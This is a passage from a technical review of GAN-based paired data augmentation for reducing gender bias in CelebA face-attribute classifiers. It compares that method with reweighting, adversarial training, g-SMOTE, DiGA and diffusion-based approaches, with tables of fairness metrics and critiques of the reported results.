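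Much of this weakness probably comes from the method's reliance on one biased GAN. If very few men in the photographs have arched eyebrows, the GAN has few examples to learn from, and the sample used to fit the hyperplanes also contains few such faces. Synthetic faces with this rare combination are then likely to be the least convincing and the worst labelled, although they matter most for training the classifier. Domain-independent training avoids this problem because it uses only real photographs.

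### Ease of learning

According to Nam and colleagues, whose work Ramaswamy and colleagues cite, a correlation in the data harms a classifier only if the protected attribute is easier for the network to learn than the target. For example, if hats are easier to recognise than gender, the network is unlikely to use gender as a shortcut for predicting hats.

To check whether this affects their method, Ramaswamy and colleagues put pairs of CelebA attributes in competition to see which one a network learned more readily. Gender was easier to learn than every attribute except glasses and hats, which may be why gender bias is so common in face classifiers. Youth was harder to learn than all but four other attributes. They then repeated the augmentation with glasses and with youth as the protected attribute. The table gives the average improvement over the baseline, so a negative number means the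 bias got worse.

| Protected attribute | Target attributes | DEO | BA | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 19 harder | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Gender | 2 easier | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| | 17 harder | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Youth | 15 easier | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| | 4 harder | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

DEO and BA improve more when the target is harder to learn than the protected attribute, as the theory predicts. But one of the groups compared for gender has only two attributes, and one of those for youth has only four. When the target is easier to learn, the method barely improves DEO and makes KL slightly worse. It would therefore do little to reduce age bias in a CelebA classifier for most attributes.

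### Weighted and adversarial training

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested two older remedies, reweighting (which they call weighted training) and adversarial training, on the same 20 attributes. The baseline row below combines the first table's baseline results for the two kinds of attribute.

| Method | AP | DEO | BA | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.3 | 19.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Paired | 81.5 | 16.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
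| Weighted | 79.6 | 5.7 | −2.8 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial | 81.3 | 23.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Compared with no remedy, adversarial training worsened DEO and BA but improved KL. It also performed poorly in the earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues.

Weighted training reduced DEO by almost 14 points, about five times as much as paired augmentation did. It also lowered AP more, but it reduced DEO by about five points for each point of AP lost, compared with about three for paired augmentation. Ramaswamy and colleagues object that weighted training's BA is strongly negative, which they take to mean that the bias has reversed, and that its low AP suggests it reduces bias by making wrong predictions.

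The objection about accuracy is fair, but the one about direction claims more than the BA value supports. A negative BA means that the predicted rates for men and women are closer together than the true rates, or that their order has reversed. In the painting example from the first section, BA was −0.05 for a classifier that still reported painting for 70% of women and 30% of men. The weighted classifier does distort the true rates more than the others, which matters if the goal is to preserve those rates. For someone who mainly wants equal miss rates, it is the best of the four.

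### Other generators

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared their method with Fairness GAN on the "attractive" label. To match the conditions of that work, they trained a classifier on their synthetic pairs alone. It missed 6% of the women and 27% of the men labelled attractive, while a classifier trained on data from the equal-opportunity version of Fairness GAN missed 21% and 44%. The new classifier missed far fewer people in both groups, but the gap between the groups barely changed, from 23 points to 21.

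The comparison is also imperfect because Sattigeri and colleagues had used a different classifier and tested it on a random tenth of CelebA, so some of the difference in accuracy may not come from the synthetic faces. The printed results also contain at least one mistake. For men, the Princeton classifier's reported false positive rate is 39%, its false negative rate is 27% and its overall error is 18%. The overall error is a weighted average of the other two rates, so it can't be lower than both.

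The comparison with Sharmanska and colleagues used smiling as the target and gender and age as the protected attributes, so each synthetic face had three partners. Sharmanska and colleagues had also proposed that the classifier answer only when it gives the same prediction for a photograph and its altered versions. Ramaswamy and colleagues reproduced their method and compared the average difference in error rates between the four age-and-gender groups. Paired augmentation did better, with 0.34 against 0.54 for false negatives and 0.23 against 0.46 for false positives. The paper does not give units. The reproduced figures don't match the differences of about three percentage points that Sharmanska and colleagues had reported, whether read as fractions or as percentages, so only the ranking is of much use.

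### Two extensions

The basic method uses the same hyperplane for the target attribute regardless of gender, which works poorly for gender-dependent attributes. If annotators apply a later age cut-off for "young" to men than to women, the method may pair an image of a man who just counts as young with one of a woman of the same apparent age who doesn't, and give both the same label.

The first extension therefore fits separate target hyperplanes to male and female faces. For a face on the male side of the gender boundary, the partner has to satisfy

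$$\mathbf{w}_{t,-1}\cdot\mathbf{z}' + b_{t,-1} = \mathbf{w}_{t,1}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b_{t,1}, \qquad h_g(\mathbf{z}') = -h_g(\mathbf{z})$$

where the subscripts 1 and −1 mark the hyperplanes for men and women. The man who just counts as young by the standard for men becomes a woman who just counts as young by the standard for women. Ramaswamy and colleagues look for the nearest such partner by gradient descent, and after each step they project the point back to where both conditions hold. If the two target hyperplanes are the same, the result is the original method.

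On the validation images, separate hyperplanes reduced DEO on gender-dependent attributes from 21.4 to 17.2, BA from 1.5 to 0.4 and KL from 1.2 to 1.0, while AP stayed at 78.1. This improves on the basic method without reducing accuracy. Results on gender-independent attributes changed little (DEO went from 13.9 to 13.1), as one would expect if the annotators used the same standard for everyone.

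Whether a lower DEO makes a classifier fairer depends on whether one accepts the annotators' labels as the standard, because DEO is calculated from the classifier's disagreements with those labels. The annotators applied a double standard to "young", and a classifier with a lower DEO for that attribute still follows it, though more evenly.

The second extension is an attempt to apply the method to real photographs, not only to faces the GAN has made. It uses GAN inversion, which searches for the latent vector that best reproduces a given photograph. Ramaswamy and colleagues inverted the real training images, moved the resulting vectors across the gender boundary and added the new faces with the photographs' own labels. In principle, this avoids relying on the baseline to label these images.

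Inversion made no appreciable difference. AP was 82.4 with it and 82.6 without it, and BA and KL did not change. The paper gives a DEO of 1.4 with inversion and 1.5 without, about a tenth of the 16.1 it reports elsewhere for the basic method on the same attributes and validation set. These DEO figures are therefore probably misprints, but the other measures show no benefit from inversion.

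## Drawbacks named by the authors and tests by others, 2021 to 2026

In a talk on 25 January 2021, Russakovsky called paired augmentation "much better on all 3 fairness metrics" than the baseline. "Much" overstates the modest gains on CelebA, but her comparisons with other methods match the paper, including the finding that domain-independent training is still best at high skew. She also listed three drawbacks: the classifiers that the method relies on must be "at least reasonable", the method "might add other correlations", and "GANs are tricky".

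Some of those classifiers were poor. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the latent-space hyperplane for earrings had an average precision (AP) of 56.9 on women's faces and 3.0 on men's. Its accuracy on men was 96.3%, but only because few of them wear earrings. For blond hair, AP was 82.7 on women and 19.8 on men. Yet a hyperplane's AP did not clearly predict how well the method worked. For earrings, the difference in equality of opportunity (DEO) improved by 8.2 points, one of the larger gains.

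Evidence also supports the worry about other correlations. When Ramaswamy and colleagues balanced the data for other attributes, the baseline's score for "attractive" shifted by 0.34 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores for arched eyebrows and youth shifted by 0.31 and 0.27, while those for hats and grey hair shifted by less than 0.07. Part of the shift may come from the baseline rather than the faces. In *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022), Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues found that 68% of women and 28% of men in their CelebA training set were labelled attractive, so a classifier that had learned those labels would change its score with gender alone.

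Side effects like these can create a new shortcut. In the earlier example of 100 faces, hats and glasses go together. If hats are unrelated to age in the original faces, but removing glasses makes a face look younger and adding them makes it look older, then hats will go with youth among the partners. This happens because 40 of the 50 people with hats lose their glasses and look younger, while 40 of the 50 without hats gain glasses and look older. But if hats had gone with older faces only because of the glasses, the same shift would have weakened that correlation.

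Using gender as the protected attribute raises a further problem because the label's meaning is unclear. Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret "Male" as perceived gender, but say it might instead mean sex assigned at birth or gender identity. They also warn that altering gender in images, or classifying people by it, can perpetuate harmful stereotypes. Their method does both, though it needs few gender labels. On four attributes, DEO was 11.1 with ten labelled images and 9.6 with all 162,770, a difference within the error bars.

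### Equal error rates and levelling down

DEO measures only the gap between two groups, so it can fall even when a classifier gets worse for both. A classifier that finds 90% of women's smiles and 80% of men's has a DEO of 10. One that finds 75% and 73% is worse for both groups but has a DEO of 2, and one that never reports a smile has a DEO of zero.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, argue that many fairness methods work in this way. They split a group's error into label noise $N$, systematic error $B$ and variance $V$, the extra error that comes from having learned from one particular training set. The gap between groups $a$ and $b$ is then

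$$\left|\,(N_a + B_a + V_a) - (N_b + B_b + V_b)\,\right| \approx |V_a - V_b|$$

The approximation holds for large networks because they fit their training images almost perfectly, and because most datasets give each image only one label, so there is no disagreement between labels to count as noise. A method that equalises errors on the training images therefore has almost nothing to correct. It can still narrow the error gap on new images by making the classifier worse. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that unsuitable synthetic images might have this effect, and give paired augmentation as a possible example.

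The theory is inconclusive because, as they point out, more varied training data can also reduce variance, so they ran the test. They wrote their own implementation of paired augmentation, used a different GAN, and trained on 13 of the 14 gender-independent attributes, leaving out earrings. They recommend judging methods by worst-group accuracy, which here is the lower of the two genders' accuracies. In the table, the true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. The last three rows have their own baseline because they come from a different code base, in which one network learns all the attributes.

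| Method | Worst-group accuracy | True positive rate, better group | True positive rate, worse group | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.14 | 73.88 | 61.34 | 12.54 |
| Paired | 89.85 | 70.36 | 61.25 | 9.11 |
| g-SMOTE | 90.35 | 73.43 | 58.32 | 15.11 |
| Adaptive g-SMOTE | 90.36 | 74.06 | 59.78 | 14.28 |
| Baseline, one network | 89.52 | 72.29 | 57.09 | 15.20 |
| Weighted | 89.06 | 67.41 | 59.74 | 7.67 |
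| Domain-independent | 88.93 | 75.61 | 66.05 | 9.56 |

All seven earlier methods they tested, including four not shown here, had lower worst-group accuracy than their baselines. For paired augmentation the loss is only 0.29 points, and the averages have no intervals. The change in true positive rates is more damaging, because DEO improved by 3.4 points only as a result of a 3.5-point drop for the better-served group, and the worse-served group gained nothing.

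On the same figures, by contrast, domain-independent training found a larger share of real cases (the true positive rate) in both groups, with a gain of 9.0 points in the worse-served one. Its accuracy still fell, so it must have raised more false alarms. Zietlow and colleagues prefer accuracy because a classifier can raise its true positive rate just by predicting the attribute more often. But accuracy can mislead when an attribute is rare. Only 4.9% of CelebA's training images show a hat, so a classifier that never predicts one is right about 95% of the time.

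Their alternative, g-SMOTE, also makes synthetic faces in a GAN's latent space, but without flipping. It finds the latent vector of a real photograph, picks a few of its nearest neighbours with the same target label, and draws a random point from the region between them. The new face gets their shared label. The adaptive version checks held-out images after each training step and adds faces for whichever group is doing worst. Both versions raised worst-group accuracy by about 0.2 points, but they made DEO worse, and the resulting classifiers found fewer real cases in the worse-served group.

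The adaptive version of g-SMOTE did much better when Zietlow and colleagues defined four groups by combining gender and target attribute. On 32 attributes and 160,000 training images, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and DEO fell from 22.0 to 12.3, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Without the adaptive step, g-SMOTE had almost no effect.

Rajabi and colleagues also reimplemented paired augmentation, this time with the original type of GAN, a smaller classifier (ResNet-18) and five passes through the data instead of 20. They report adding 160,000 synthetic images, half as many as the Princeton group did.

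| Attributes | AP, baseline | AP, paired | DEO, baseline | DEO, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistently labelled | 66.7 | 64.1 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Gender-dependent | 79.0 | 76.3 | 24.3 | 24.0 |
| Gender-independent | 84.3 | 83.1 | 16.3 | 14.2 |

Every change is in the same direction as in the original paper, but DEO improves less and AP falls more. On gender-dependent attributes, the method lowered AP by 2.7 points and barely changed DEO. On gender-independent attributes, the estimated improvement in DEO is 2.8 points in the original paper, 3.4 from Zietlow and colleagues and 2.1 from Rajabi and colleagues. These estimates agree well, so the original result is unlikely to be due to chance, although all three come from CelebA.

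Rajabi and colleagues' own method edits the photographs given to the classifier and doesn't change the classifier itself. A network redraws each image so that predictions of attractiveness and gender become statistically independent. Its DEO was 12.4, 17.2 and 11.4 on the three kinds of attribute, better than with paired augmentation in each case. Its AP was two to three points lower than with paired augmentation on the first two kinds and slightly higher on the third.

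### Biased hyperplanes

Russakovsky had listed as one of the method's advantages that it "ensures independence between attributes in the generated data". This is true of the scores that the hyperplanes assign, but it is true of the faces themselves only if the hyperplanes are right. In 2024, Zhang, He and colleagues explained in *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* why the hyperplanes may be wrong.

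Zhang and colleagues model a latent vector as two noisy sets of features, one produced by the target attribute, such as smiling, and one by an attribute correlated with it in the data, such as gender. Because the smile features are noisy, gender provides extra evidence about whether a face is smiling. They prove that regularised logistic regression, a standard way to fit a flat boundary, will then give gender some weight. The proof doesn't cover the support vector machine that Ramaswamy and colleagues used, but gender is useful evidence for that classifier too.

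A small example shows the damage this can do. Let the first coordinate measure how much of a hat a face really has and the second how much of a pair of glasses, with zero as the dividing line for both. The glasses hyperplane is correct, with $\mathbf{w}_g = (0, 1)$, but the hat hyperplane leans towards glasses, with $\mathbf{w}_t = (0.8, 0.6)$. Take a bareheaded person with glasses, $\mathbf{z} = (-0.5, 1)$. The formula for the partner gives

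$$\mathbf{z}' = (-0.5, 1) - \frac{2}{0.64}\,(-0.48, 0.64) = (1, -1)$$

The learned hat score is 0.2 before and after, as the method requires, but the real hat coordinate has gone from −0.5 to 1, so a hat has appeared. Both faces get the baseline classifier's label for the original image, which is "no hat" if the classifier is correct. The training set then contains a face with a hat and no glasses, the combination it lacked, but with the wrong label.

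Plain reflection would have given $(-0.5, -1)$, which is correct, so the correction causes the error here. Faces far from the boundary are safer. For example, $(-2, 1)$ moves to $(-0.5, -1)$ and stays bareheaded. On CelebA, the corrected move produced clearly better training data than plain reflection, so the hyperplanes there were probably not tilted enough for the correction to do more harm than good.

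Zhang and colleagues exploit this flaw in DiGA, a method that needs no labels for the protected attribute. They fit two smile boundaries with different regularisation strengths, so that each depends on gender to a different degree, then subtract one from the other in proportions chosen to cancel out the smile and leave a gender direction. To find those proportions, they edited 100 photographs in both directions and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check whether each person's smile, or lack of one, was preserved. Even with the best proportions, CLIP's classification stayed the same for only 84.5% of the edited images.

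DiGA then edits each training image by random amounts in both directions and trains a network to represent the two versions alike. In one test, 90% of the training images showed smiling women or unsmiling men. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 81.9% for the worst of the four combinations of gender and smiling, and from 88.2% to 88.4% overall. The main comparison omits methods that need protected labels, so it doesn't show whether DiGA beats paired augmentation. A more relevant test found that editing by random amounts worked better than editing by one fixed amount.

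### Gender cues beyond the face

Russakovsky's group next asked how much of an image carries information about gender. For *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), Meister, Zhao, Ramaswamy, Russakovsky and colleagues trained classifiers to tell images of women from images of men in COCO and a similar collection, OpenImages. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random image of a woman above a random image of a man, so guessing scores 50%.

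With the person covered by a rectangle, AUC was still 70.8% on COCO and about 63% on OpenImages. With only the average red, green and blue of the whole image, it was 58.0% and 59.1%. They attribute this to many of the men being on grassy sports fields and many of the women appearing in close-up. They also examined an adversarial method that erases gender cues from images, and found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed were background, including some that show objects the classifier is supposed to recognise. They conclude that removing gender cues from such datasets is largely infeasible, and recommend methods that take gender into account openly, such as separate classifiers for each group.

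Paired augmentation balances gender cues instead of removing them, so the finding by Meister and colleagues counts against it less than against adversarial training. But it balances only the cues that change when the face crosses the hyperplane. Suppose men wear hats more often and stand in front of grass more often, and the move changes the face but not the background. A man in a hat in front of grass is then paired with a woman in a hat in front of grass, so hats remain correlated with grass. CelebA's tightly cropped faces leave less room for this problem than COCO's scenes do, and Meister and colleagues did not study CelebA.

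Ramaswamy, Russakovsky and others also went back to collecting real images. In 2023 they released GeoDE, a set of 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, which people in six regions of the world took at their request. It contains no faces, so it can't replace CelebA here, but it avoids both the generator's biases and the guessed labels. Zietlow and colleagues likewise advise anyone who isn't tied to a fixed benchmark to gather more real data for the group on which the classifier does worst.

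### Diffusion models and the amount of synthetic data

In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, first posted in November 2025, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) started from Stable Diffusion to get around a GAN's shortage of rare examples. This diffusion model had already learned from a vast number of other images. It turns random noise into an image step by step, following a text description.

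They used the model both as it was and fine-tuned on each group's photographs. Their most elaborate version, Clustered DreamBooth, sorts each group into clusters of similar images and fine-tunes a separate model on each cluster. They generated 5,000 images per group, kept the best 75% and trained a classifier on those. They then refitted only its last layer on the real photographs, so the biased data could not change the rest of the network.

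The table gives their results for blond hair on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest accuracy among four groups, defined by hair colour and gender, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Zietlow and colleagues. Group-DRO uses no synthetic images and trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. In the severe version, 99.9% of the training images follow the stereotype.

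| Method | Worst-group accuracy, original data | Worst-group accuracy, severe bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.8 | 31.7 |
| Group-DRO | 88.9 | 27.2 |
| Stable Diffusion, no fine-tuning | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 84.1 | 81.8 |

Group-DRO performs best on the original data, without any synthetic images. Under severe bias its performance collapses because it has almost no blond men to learn from, while the diffusion methods get only slightly worse. Paired augmentation was also weakest under severe bias. For the severe version, Basu and colleagues generated images of blond men with models fine-tuned on blond women, which works only because Stable Diffusion can already generate men. The approach worked less well on UTKFace, another face dataset, where many of the images were irrelevant or unrealistic and Clustered DreamBooth reached 60.5%, compared with 67.8% for Stable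 Diffusion without fine-tuning.

Basu and colleagues cite paired augmentation but did not test it. They found that mixing real and synthetic images in a single round of training, as the Princeton method does, worked worse than their two-stage training. They suspect that the two kinds of image differ too much.

In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, posted in November 2026, Ma, Zhang and Zhang study how many synthetic images each group should get. They prove that, under certain conditions, a gap in true positive rates arises between two groups if the target attribute is more common in one of them or if one is larger than the other.

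The painting example from the first section shows how the first kind works. There, 75% of the women and 25% of the men paint, so the odds are 3 and 1/3, and the odds ratio (OR) is 9. If one adds men who paint until 75% of the men do, the log-odds that an ideal classifier assigns to painting for an image $x$ rise by

$$\log\left(1 + (\mathrm{OR} - 1)\,\omega(x)\right)$$

where $\omega(x)$ is the share of men among the painters who look like $x$. If that share is one half, the odds are multiplied by 5. An image with a 25% chance of showing painting now gets 62.5%, and the classifier's answer changes from no to yes. Where all similar painters are women, nothing changes. The extra data therefore helps mostly where the classifier had been missing men.

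Ma and colleagues then analyse full balancing, which enlarges every combination of group and label to the size of the largest. In the earlier example with groups of 8, 2, 18 and 72, each would grow to 72. Pairing also removes both kinds of imbalance from the synthetic images, but it leaves hats rare. Under full balancing, the gap approaches that of a classifier trained on ideal balanced data if the sample grows and the generator's errors vanish, but those errors are hard to eliminate for rare combinations.

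Exact balance may not give the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, so Ma and colleagues propose ACASA, a search that tries different amounts of synthetic data for each combination. It tests the resulting classifiers on held-out real data and picks the amounts that give the smallest gap without letting accuracy fall below a set limit. Ramaswamy and colleagues, by contrast, added 160,000 pairs for every attribute, whatever its skew. In simulations and an analysis of real data, Ma and colleagues found substantially smaller gaps with a favourable trade-off. ACASA's limit gives some protection against levelling down, but it applies only to overall accuracy, so the classifier could still become less accurate for the worse-served group.
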